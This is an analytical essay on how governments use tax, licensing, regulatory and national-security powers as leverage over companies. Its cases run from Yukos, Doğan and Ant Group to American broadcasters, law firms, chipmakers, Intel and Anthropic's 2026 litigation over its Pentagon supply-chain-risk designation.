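A Dutch court set aside the Yukos shareholders' arbitration awards against Russia, but the appeal court in The Hague reinstated them in 2020. Russia then argued that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected its final appeal in October 2025 because Russia had raised the fraud claim too late, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025) calculates that interest had by then raised the debt above $65 billion. In March 2026 an English judge dismissed Russia's objections to enforcement, except for about $50 million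 in legal costs, according to BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026). The shareholders still need to find Russian state property that they can seize.

Even an investor who wins a claim under an investment treaty gets money but does not get the company back. The Yukos shareholders could bring a claim only because they held their shares through companies registered outside Russia. An American AI developer could not use such a treaty against the American government, because these treaties protect foreign investors.

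Arbitration can also reduce safety. A government that suspends a foreign developer's dangerous model may have to defend the order years later against a claim for billions, so a cautious minister might leave the model running.

### Doğan

In Turkey, Aydın Doğan's media group gave way even though a domestic court ruled in its favour within a year. The group owned several newspapers and television channels, some of them well known for criticising Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government. In February 2009 the tax authorities ordered it to pay 826 million lira, then $484 million, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A New Episode in the AKP’s Confrontation with the Dogan Group*. Only 133 million lira of this was overdue tax.

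Much of the dispute concerned when Doğan sold a quarter of its television company to the German publisher Axel Springer. Doğan dated the sale to January 2007. The tax office put it in 2006, claimed 115 million lira in tax and added a penalty of three times that amount, as Hürriyet's *TEXT-Official disclosure of Dogan for the notice from Tax Office* shows. Which year a sale belongs to is an ordinary tax question, but the size of the penalty made the dispute a threat to the group.

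In September the authorities presented a second, much larger set of demands, which brought the total to $3.3 billion, according to The World (2017). Other accounts put the total as high as $4.5 billion. That month the Turkish Competition Authority also opened an inquiry into the group's newspapers. It eventually found that they had abused their position in the newspaper advertising market (*Investigation concerning the Doğan Group Companies concluded*, 2011).

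Turkish courts ruled both for and against Doğan. Early in 2010 a tax court ruled for the group on the February demand, and Turkey's highest administrative court upheld that ruling a year later, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *$4.5 billion tax conspiracy by Gülenists against Doğan Group*. But the group lost a separate case worth 713 million lira and had mixed results in challenging the second set of demands, according to Bianet's *Dogan Media Group Appeals Heavy Tax Fine*. The ministry therefore had at least some legal basis for its claims.

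In November 2009, before the last appeal and with settlement talks about to begin, Doğan announced that he would sell five newspapers to Axel Springer. That sale evidently fell through, because the group later sold two of the five, *Milliyet* and *Vatan*, for $74 million. An analyst quoted in TurkofAmerica's *Dogan Agrees to Sell Two Turkish Newspapers for $74 Million* thought this was much less than Doğan had paid for *Vatan* alone. The group also sold a television channel. The government forgave most of the fine after negotiations, according to an account archived by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Around the same time, several editors of the most critical outlets lost their jobs, and many journalists resigned in protest at growing self-censorship.

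Nobody has published an agreement tying the editors' departure to the fine, and a newspaper owner may have commercial reasons to sell. The group's own *Hürriyet Daily News* later blamed the tax demands on officials loyal to the preacher Fethullah Gülen, whom the government accuses of organising the 2016 coup attempt. That account suited a media group that still had to operate under Erdoğan, and it doesn't explain why the government negotiated over the fines when it could have withdrawn them.

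The Turkish case matters for the bargaining model in the previous section because it shows how little piecemeal relief can help a firm. Winning one case in a year did little for Doğan while a much larger demand was outstanding. A firm in that position has to survive all the claims against it together, and the state can usually add claims faster than judges decide them.

### Ant and Alibaba

Chinese regulators disciplined Ant Group largely without using tax or criminal law. Ant runs a huge payments and lending business and is an affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba. Jack Ma founded Alibaba and controlled Ant. In a speech in Shanghai in October 2020, he accused China's financial regulators of stifling innovation. Ten days later, and two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended Ant's $37 billion share offering. The exchange cited changes in financial regulation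 that might leave Ant unable to meet the listing conditions.

The regulators had good reason to worry about Ant's lending. Its apps arranged consumer loans on an enormous scale, but banks supplied nearly all the money. Ant earned fees on each loan, while the banks carried most of the losses if its credit scoring was wrong. The day before the suspension, regulators published draft rules that would have required online lenders to provide at least 30 percent of the money in such joint loans. If officials believed that Ant's business model had to change, it was fairer to say so before investors bought the shares than afterwards.

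They could have said so months earlier, though, and Ma's speech is the obvious explanation for why they acted when they did. The risk may have been genuine, and the speech may have decided the timing.

China's central bank then took charge of a restructuring of Ant that lasted more than two years. In January 2023 Ma gave up control, cutting his share of the votes from more than half to about 6 percent. That July regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) and ordered it to close a crowdfunded scheme for members' medical costs, according to Insurance Journal's *China Ends Ant Group's Regulatory Revamp With Fine of $984M* (2023). Caixin Global (2023) reported that the central bank listed breaches in corporate governance, consumer protection, payments, money-laundering controls and the sale of investment funds. Ant still lacked the licence it needed as a financial holding company,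 which left regulators with leverage over it.

Ant could absorb the fine, having earned 9.6 billion yuan in a single quarter, according to Fortune (2023). Losing the share offering and its founder's control hurt the company and Ma far more. Regulators achieved both without having to prove any violation in court, and no judge reviewed the suspension or the restructuring.

The state-run Global Times cited experts who saw the fines as regulation "rather than suppression". The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada noted that the central bank also named Ant's rival Tencent among the violators. This supports the experts' view, since it shows that the campaign extended beyond one outspoken founder. Regulators had separately fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for preventing merchants from selling on competing sites.

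Chinese authorities have also taken "golden shares" in technology companies, which are small stakes, typically 1 percent, with special rights such as a board seat or a veto over some decisions. In early 2023, a state-backed fund acquired one in an Alibaba media subsidiary. The other owners keep nearly all the profits, so this would hardly count as expropriation in the usual sense, but a board seat gives the state a regular say inside the firm without having to threaten a suspension.

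### China's registration of generative AI

China applies a licensing power to AI itself. Under rules in force since August 2023, the provider of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register the service with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and file its algorithm with the central office. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing". The provider may not open the service to the public until officials have assessed it and accepted the registration, although the Chinese term suggests mere paperwork.

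The assessment covers politics as well as safety. The rules require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or damages national unity. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical thresholds for compliance. The developer builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on political content, discrimination, privacy and other risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. It must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. Some of the permitted questions are about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

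Chinese companies have continued to launch products under the regime. By March 2025, 346 services had registered, including the chatbot of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer (CGTN, *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority*, 2025). By February 2026, the number had risen to 796, and another 481 applications or functions had completed a simpler local registration (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Each live product must display its registration number, so unregistered ones are easy to spot.

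Developers that want to sell their models train them to pass the regulator's review, so the regulator can keep close control while approving many models and seldom needs to threaten anyone.

None of this is misuse as defined earlier, because the law grants the power partly to control political content, and officials use it for that. A court asking whether the regulator had kept to the law's purpose would find nothing wrong. Protection against such a regime has to come from limits on what a legislature may write into a licensing law, such as a constitutional guarantee of free speech.

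### What the cases share, and where they differ

In all four cases the government had a plausible legal complaint. The European Court of Human Rights found that investigators could reasonably suspect Gusinsky of fraud, Yukos's trading companies were shams, Doğan lost some of its tax cases, and Ant's lending put banks at risk. A genuine violation is therefore weak evidence of why officials acted. The penalty they chose and what persuaded them to stop are better evidence. If a prosecutor drops a fraud charge because the defendant has sold his television channel, the prosecutor was probably not concerned about fraud.

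Officials in each country also had several legal means of pressure. After Gusinsky escaped the first fraud case, they could still use his debts to Gazprom against him. Doğan faced tax inspectors and the competition authority at the same time, and Ant depended on regulators for both its listing and its licences. A developer well protected against emergency orders could still receive a ruinous tax bill. This is a reason to rely on general protections, such as independent courts, as well as on the wording of any one statute.

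The cases differ most in who ended up with the company. State-controlled firms took over NTV and Yukos's main oil business. Doğan sold two newspapers and a television channel after the fines. In 2018 he sold his media group, including its flagship paper *Hürriyet*, to another Turkish company, Demirören Holding. Ant's shareholders kept their shares, though its founder lost control.

Ant is probably the closest precedent for an AI developer. Unlike an oil field, an AI developer can lose much of its value after a seizure, because its researchers can resign and its models soon go out of date without them. A government that wanted a working AI company would do better to leave the owners and staff in place and gain a say in their decisions. It would have the most leverage just before a share sale, when even a short delay is expensive and investors are watching for trouble with regulators.

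## How have American officials used licences and investigations as leverage?

Neither Ant nor Gusinsky got timely help from a court at home. American judges often rule against the government, and a firm can sometimes get a ruling within days. Officials have still obtained concessions from American companies, including companies that would probably have won in court.

### Nixon, the *Washington Post* and the tax service

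In an Oval Office conversation taped on 15 September 1972, President Richard Nixon told his aides that the *Washington Post*, which was investigating the Watergate burglary, would have "damnable, damnable problems". He pointed out that the paper's parent company also owned television stations and would have to renew their licences.

Broadcasters then had to renew their licences every three years, and anyone could apply to take over a licence at renewal. Around the new year, groups of local businessmen filed four such challenges against the company's stations in Jacksonville and Miami. One challenger had been Nixon's campaign finance chairman in Florida. Katharine Graham, who ran the company, wrote in her memoir *Personal History* that its shares lost more than half their value and that defending the licences cost well over a million dollars. The challenges can't explain the whole fall, because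 the stock market crashed in the same period.

The company kept both stations, and the *Post* went on reporting. The tape proves that Nixon wanted to use the licences against the paper, but nobody has proved that he arranged the challenges. He may not have needed to, because the law let private rivals start a proceeding, and the company had to pay for its defence whether or not the regulator took the rivals seriously.

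Nixon needed officials to carry out his plans for the tax service, and some refused. Four days before that conversation, the White House lawyer John Dean had given the head of the Internal Revenue Service, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 supporters and staff of Nixon's election opponent, George McGovern. Dean wanted the service to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters locked it in his safe. Congressional committee staff later found no sign that the service had singled out the people on the list.

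In August 1972, the Internal Revenue Service gave in to pressure from White House aides and questioned Lawrence O'Brien, who had just stepped down as Democratic Party chairman and was working on McGovern's campaign. The questioning produced no scandal. From 1969 to 1973, a special unit of the service also kept files on about 11,000 people and organisations, many of them chosen for their political activity. In July 1974, the House Judiciary Committee included the attempts to misuse tax audits in its articles of impeachment against Nixon, who resigned the next month. Congress has since made it a crime for a president to request an audit of a particular taxpayer.

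### Paramount's settlement and merger

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses television stations and must approve any sale that transfers their licences. In 2024 Paramount, which owned the CBS network, agreed to an $8 billion merger with the film company Skydance. That October Donald Trump, then a candidate, sued CBS over its editing of an interview with his opponent, Kamala Harris, eventually demanding $20 billion. Brendan Carr, whom Trump made chairman of the FCC in January 2025, revived an FCC complaint about the same interview.

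Many lawyers thought the lawsuit was weak, but at the start of July 2025 Paramount agreed to pay $16 million without apologising, with most of the money going towards Trump's future presidential library. About three weeks later the FCC approved the merger by two votes to one. Skydance promised to have no diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS.

The payment was 0.2 percent of the merger's value, so it made commercial sense if Paramount thought it would bring approval even slightly closer. Paramount and Carr both said that the lawsuit had nothing to do with the merger, and no published document connects them. The claim that Paramount paid for approval is therefore an allegation, though the timing makes it a reasonable one. Skydance's offer of an ombudsman, by contrast, is on record. The FCC would have had great difficulty defending an order that imposed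 a bias monitor on a news network, but Skydance volunteered one while its application was pending, so there was no order for a judge to review.

### Jimmy Kimmel and ABC's licences

In September 2025 Carr objected to remarks that Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host on ABC, had made after the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast, according to CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses after network alleged retaliation*. ABC (2026) quoted the rest of the warning in its later lawsuit, that companies could take action on Kimmel or there would be "additional work for the FCC ahead". ABC suspended the show within hours and restored it within a week. Nexstar, which owned many of the local stations that carry ABC's programmes, had also dropped the show while waiting for the FCC to approve a $6.2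 billion acquisition.

In April 2026 Kimmel joked that the president's wife had "the glow of an expectant widow". Trump told ABC to fire him. The following day the FCC ordered all eight ABC-owned stations to apply within 30 days to renew their licences, as Bloomberg Government's *FCC Plans Early Review of ABC Licenses After Kimmel Flap* (2026) reported. The licences were due for renewal between 2028 and 2031. The FCC had not demanded an early renewal for more than fifty years, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, and had never demanded one from all of a network's own stations at once.

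The government gave an explanation unrelated to Kimmel. The FCC's *Defendants' Combined Motion to Dismiss, Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Relief* (2026) says that the agency had been investigating ABC's parent company, Disney, for a year over discrimination in its diversity programmes, and that Disney had given deficient answers. A long-standing rule allows early renewal when it helps an investigation. The motion adds that the agency had made no decision and that the stations could keep broadcasting in the meantime.

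ABC filed its applications on the last permitted day while calling the order unlawful, according to Washington Examiner's *ABC objects to 'unlawful' early license renewal for television stations* (2026). It sued in August. At a hearing in October, the judge, Loren AliKhan, asked what else the FCC could have done to get the information it wanted. The government's lawyer wasn't sure, but after consulting colleagues he said the agency could have issued a subpoena or fined Disney. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) also reports Disney's point that the agency complained about the company's answers only 17 days after announcing the reviews.

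These are the most damaging facts for the FCC. An agency that mainly wanted documents would normally subpoena them before putting eight licences in question. Still, discrimination would be a legitimate reason to investigate a broadcaster, and Disney's answers may have been poor.

Judge AliKhan blocked the FCC's reviews of ABC's licences on 25 November 2026. She counted eleven occasions in two years on which Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences over its programmes, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". Her preliminary ruling found that ABC had shown "at this stage" that retaliation caused the reviews (quoted in Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). The court therefore considers an improper motive likely, but the FCC disputes this.

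The case also shows how much an official can gain from a licensing threat before losing in court. ABC's stations never went off the air, so the daily loss in the bargaining model was close to zero. The threat was the lasting loss of eight stations that serve six of the ten largest American markets. According to ABC's lawyers, the network had changed some of its programming under pressure by the time of the ruling. It streamed a presidential address in July that it would otherwise have ignored, and put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television. A daytime talk show, *The View*, stopped inviting candidates before the elections. ABC had a legal interest in describing these decisions as forced, because such harm helped it obtain the injunction, but they are consistent with fear of losing its licences.

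The court ruled nearly seven months after the FCC's order. ABC waited sixteen weeks before suing, so the court was responsible for about half of that delay.

AliKhan also declined to forbid the FCC from coercing ABC by other formal or informal means. Carr has promised to appeal and says the agency is acting against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts", according to TV Technology's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court Striking Down ABC License Review*.

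Disney had already made concessions when it faced the licence reviews. In December 2024 it paid $16 million, the same sum as Paramount, to settle another lawsuit by Trump, which many outside experts thought Disney could have won. It then suspended Kimmel, seven months before the reviews. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, said in a statement published by the FCC that "no amount of capitulation" would protect media companies. Disney's experience supports her view. Neither side will admit to having made such a bargain, so the company can't hold the government to it.

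### The orders against law firms

In the spring of 2025, Trump used large law firms' dealings with the government as leverage against them, because he had no licence to withhold. His executive orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, barred the firms' staff from federal buildings and ended federal contracts. The firms had investigated or sued him, employed people who had, or worked for his opponents. The order against Perkins Coie, for example, cited its work for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign.

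The orders also threatened government contracts held by the firms' clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. A defence manufacturer satisfied with its lawyers might still replace them to protect its own sales.

Perkins Coie sued on 11 March 2025, five days after Trump signed the order against it, and a judge blocked most of the order the next day. Three other firms, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, also sued. By the end of June, four district judges had ruled the orders unconstitutional and barred the government from enforcing them.

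Nine firms made deals instead. Only Paul Weiss had received such an order, and Trump withdrew it in return for $40 million of free legal work on causes his administration supported. The other eight each promised $100 million or $125 million of such work to avoid an order. The pledges total $940 million, which the White House describes as almost $1 billion.

The Justice Department says that the orders addressed racial discrimination in hiring and risks to national security, and that judges had intruded on the president's powers. In March 2026 it asked to drop its appeal, then withdrew the request within a day. Three appeal judges heard the case on 14 May. On 19 November the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, spoke of the judges' opinion as still to come and thought the government might take the case to the Supreme Court, according to *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court* (Simson, 2026).

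Much of the appeal concerns security clearances, which the government says no court may review. One judge asked whether a future Democratic president could revoke the clearance of every lawyer who represents a Republican. The government's lawyer agreed that courts could do nothing about it and said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new legislation, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*. If the appeal judges accept this argument, officials will still be able to use clearances as a means of pressure without court review. That would matter to an AI developer whose engineers need clearances to work on military systems.

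Improper motive is better established here than in the ABC case, because the four judges gave final rulings, although the appeal could still overturn them. A separate lawsuit by the American Bar Association may produce more evidence. On 16 November, a judge in that case ordered the White House to hand over drafts and memos about the orders, according to The New Republic's *Karoline Leavitt's Words Come Back to Bite Trump in Legal Fight*. The lawyers had based their request on a 2025 boast by Trump's press secretary that his team's strategy of holding large law firms "accountable" had been "tremendously successful".

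### Why firms settle cases they could win

All four law firms that sued won in the district court, and Perkins Coie got its first relief in a day. Few companies are better placed than a large law firm to judge whether an order is unconstitutional. So neither the chance of losing nor the wait for a judge can explain why nine other firms gave in.

The better explanation is that a firm can lose clients even when it wins in court, because a judge can forbid the government to punish the firm but can't order clients to stay. Brad Karp, then the chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues that a court order blocking Trump would not have solved the firm's basic problem, which was that clients saw it as out of favour with the administration.

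Suppose a law firm earns $2 billion a year and is certain to win its case. If a tenth of its business leaves when the president signs the order and stays away for a year, the firm loses $200 million in revenue by fighting. Pledging $100 million in free work would be cheaper. If only 3 percent leaves, the firm loses $60 million and should sue. Since the firm would win either way, its decision depends only on how much business it expects to lose.

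Such a loss can grow because a firm's partners can join a competitor and take clients with them, and each has more reason to leave if they expect the others to. The orders therefore threatened to cause something like a bank run. Several of the firms that sued said the orders would effectively bankrupt them, according to WHIO's *Appeals court to hear arguments over Trump's orders*. The settling firms included some of the biggest merger advisers, whose clients regularly need government approval and may have been especially nervous.

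Each settlement also made it harder for the next firm to resist, because it gave worried clients another safe firm to move to. If all the large firms had sued together, a client would have gained little by switching. But a firm that sues pays the whole cost of its case, while any precedent it wins also protects its competitors, so each firm can hope that another will sue instead.

Settling may also have cost the firms less than it appeared to. They promised lawyers' time rather than cash, and set the rates themselves. Masnick, in *law firms*, a series of posts on the blog Techdirt, relayed the legal commentator David Lat's view that the settling firms had not fared so badly. Masnick was still scathing about the firms, but wrote that it was unclear whether much of the promised work had materialised.

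Prominent lawyers resigned in protest from several of the firms that had settled, and the Democrat who is likely to chair the House Judiciary Committee from January has said that firms with deals can expect subpoenas. Lat has also found that few large firms are involved in the lawsuits against Trump's policies. Some would have stayed away anyway to avoid controversy. But if the settlements contributed, the administration gained far more than free legal work, because people who want to challenge it in court now have fewer lawyers to choose from.

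An AI developer is similarly exposed. Its researchers can leave as easily as a law firm's partners, and its business customers can often switch to another model easily, so a quick hearing alone would not fully protect it.

Disney's decision to fight in 2026 fits the same reasoning. Viewers don't stop watching a station because its licence is under review, so Disney could sue without losing its audience. Giving in would have let the government influence its programmes indefinitely.

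### Paying for permission to sell chips

The Trump administration blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, AI chips that the two companies had weakened to comply with earlier export rules. In August 2025 it agreed to license the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. The companies accepted, and neither had a reason to challenge the deal. Trump said openly that he had asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down.

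Officials argued that the H20 was an old chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Those arguments might justify granting the licence, but not charging for it. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids fees for considering a licence application. The president said openly that he wanted money, so the dispute is over whether a power that Congress granted for national security may be used to raise money.

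That question would be hard to bring before a court. The companies whose money was at stake had little reason to sue, because they preferred keeping 85 percent of the sales revenue to making no sales. A competitor or worried citizen would struggle to show that they had been personally harmed, which American courts require before they hear a case.

In December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in China, the government's share rose to 25 percent. The administration later turned that share into a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way abroad, which is at least in form a tax on imports. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None of them had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments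 to China. The policy has so far mattered more as a precedent than as a source of revenue.

### The state's share of Intel

On 7 August 2025 Trump wrote that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, was "highly CONFLICTED" and must resign immediately. The concern had a real basis, because Tan had invested in many Chinese technology companies, and Cadence, the software firm he used to run, had just pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university.

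Tan went to the White House four days later. On 22 August Intel announced that the government would take almost 10 percent of the company, or 433 million shares at $20.47 each. The government paid the $8.9 billion with grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. Tan kept his job, and Trump said that Tan had walked in "wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

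Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, defended the deal by arguing that taxpayers should get something in return for subsidies. Many governments have demanded shares from companies they support, and Intel badly needed the money. The deal also freed Intel from most of the grants' conditions. The American government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. It therefore has less formal control than a Chinese "golden share" can provide, although its stake is far larger.

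Trump's account is nevertheless close to an admission of coercion. The government could not lawfully have ordered Intel to give it shares, and by Trump's own account, Tan agreed while his job as chief executive was at risk. If Tan's Chinese investments made him a danger to national security, selling shares to the government did not remove that danger. Tan may have answered the concerns privately at their meeting, which would have given Trump a proper reason to drop his demand, but no published record shows whether he did.

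Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. On 17 November 2026 the board said it did not intend to bring him back. Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, then pressed the directors to reinstate him, and within a week they had done so, as Lau and colleagues recount. Five Democratic senators have demanded to know why the president got involved. Nothing published shows that either man mentioned export licences, but the directors knew that the company would need more of them.

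## What happened when Washington acted against Anthropic in 2026?

Intel gave way to the government, but Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand in February 2026 and sued over what officials did next. The government had to file its documents in court, so the public can see far more of how officials reached their decision than in the cases of Paramount, Intel or Nvidia.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

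American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. These facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the fullest account of the conflict.

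Anthropic's terms always barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. By January 2026, the terms allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the limits and couldn't see how the military was using the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on a new internal platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enables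 kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. The demand was therefore a general policy, though how he enforced it is a separate question.

Both sides argued their case publicly. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for hard limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

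The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. This second threat implied that the military needed Claude, although the first treated it as a danger to the military.

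Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

### The directives of 27 February

Trump announced his decision at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline. On Truth Social, he called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover.

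A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that Anthropic had shown "arrogance and betrayal" and that he was directing his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that made army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails.

Agencies began complying within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, many afraid of being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in place.

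The legal paperwork followed on 3 March, when Hegseth signed two designations under separate statutes. The first statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, grew out of Congress's fear in 2010 that foreign enemies would sabotage military computer systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Both required him to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available.

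Anthropic received notices of both designations on 4 March. In its opening brief, Anthropic (2026) noted that it did not receive the full section 4713 determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

The Pentagon's case for the section 3252 designation rested on a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, partly because the company had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

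### The first rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two places because Congress requires challenges under section 4713 to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It filed both cases on 9 March.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. Her preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued, came 17 days after Anthropic sued and 27 days after the directives. Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government could brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Her order still allowed the Pentagon to stop using Claude by lawful means.

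On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They also wrote that Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation, according to the order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), and the later dispute over motive depended on that point.

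Officials continued to work with the company in the meantime. In April Anthropic announced it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed collaboration with Amodei, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

At the hearing in Washington on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Pentagon reconsidered the designation internally and reaffirmed it on 3 June. Anthropic then filed a second petition as a precaution, according to Foretek's *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), and the court joined it to the first.

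### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin made her final decision on 27 August. She held no trial because both sides agreed that she could decide on the written record, as Parloff noted in his live account of the hearing for Lawfare.

By then, the technical concern in Michael's memo no longer held up. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, change or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A deployed model is static, so to update it Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. Michael had sworn on 17 March that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off, but a week later he wrote only about the risks of future updates.

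The government fell back on the theory that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future model. Lin pointed out that any software supplier could in principle do this, and that officials had no specific reason to suspect Anthropic. Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had questioned the Pentagon and publicly explained its refusal.

The wording of section 3252 made this a serious problem for the government. The statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law against covert attacks, which are quite different from a supplier openly insisting on a contract term and offering to leave if the customer won't accept it.

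She also found that the Pentagon had skipped the law's safeguards. Hegseth had declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His six letters to congressional committees were identical, and none contained the explanation Congress requires. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, even though he was negotiating the contract.

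Lin held that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Officials had praised Claude for two years while the same usage limits applied. Nobody had suggested that the company was a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and officials punished it one day after Amodei's statement. Michael's memo cited the company's dealings with the press. Lin found that the government had not proved, as it was required to, that it would have done the same without the criticism.

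She separately found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, because Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before they took effect. A short exchange of letters might have cleared up the mistake about Claude's controls.

The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic, and argued that he could not have meant what he wrote. But they had refused to agree to an order blocking the ban, and law firms had already been advising contractors to reconsider their ties with the company. An order with no legal basis can still do a lot of harm if the companies that receive it depend on the person who gave it.

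Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of several agencies that had taken no action or only provisional steps.

### The appeals court's ruling for the government

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one on 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed. Katsas wrote the opinion.

Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He contrasted "manipulate" with "adversary" and "subvert" in section 3252, which do suggest hostility, and accepted that Lin had reasonably found no such hostility in Anthropic, according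 to the National Law Review.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied the ordinary rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. If a museum forbids people to vandalise, deface "or otherwise alter" a statue, nobody thinks the rule covers the conservator who cleans it. She therefore read "otherwise manipulate" to mean deceptive or subversive manipulation, like the sabotage and malice mentioned earlier in the sentence. She warned that the majority would let the government label any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

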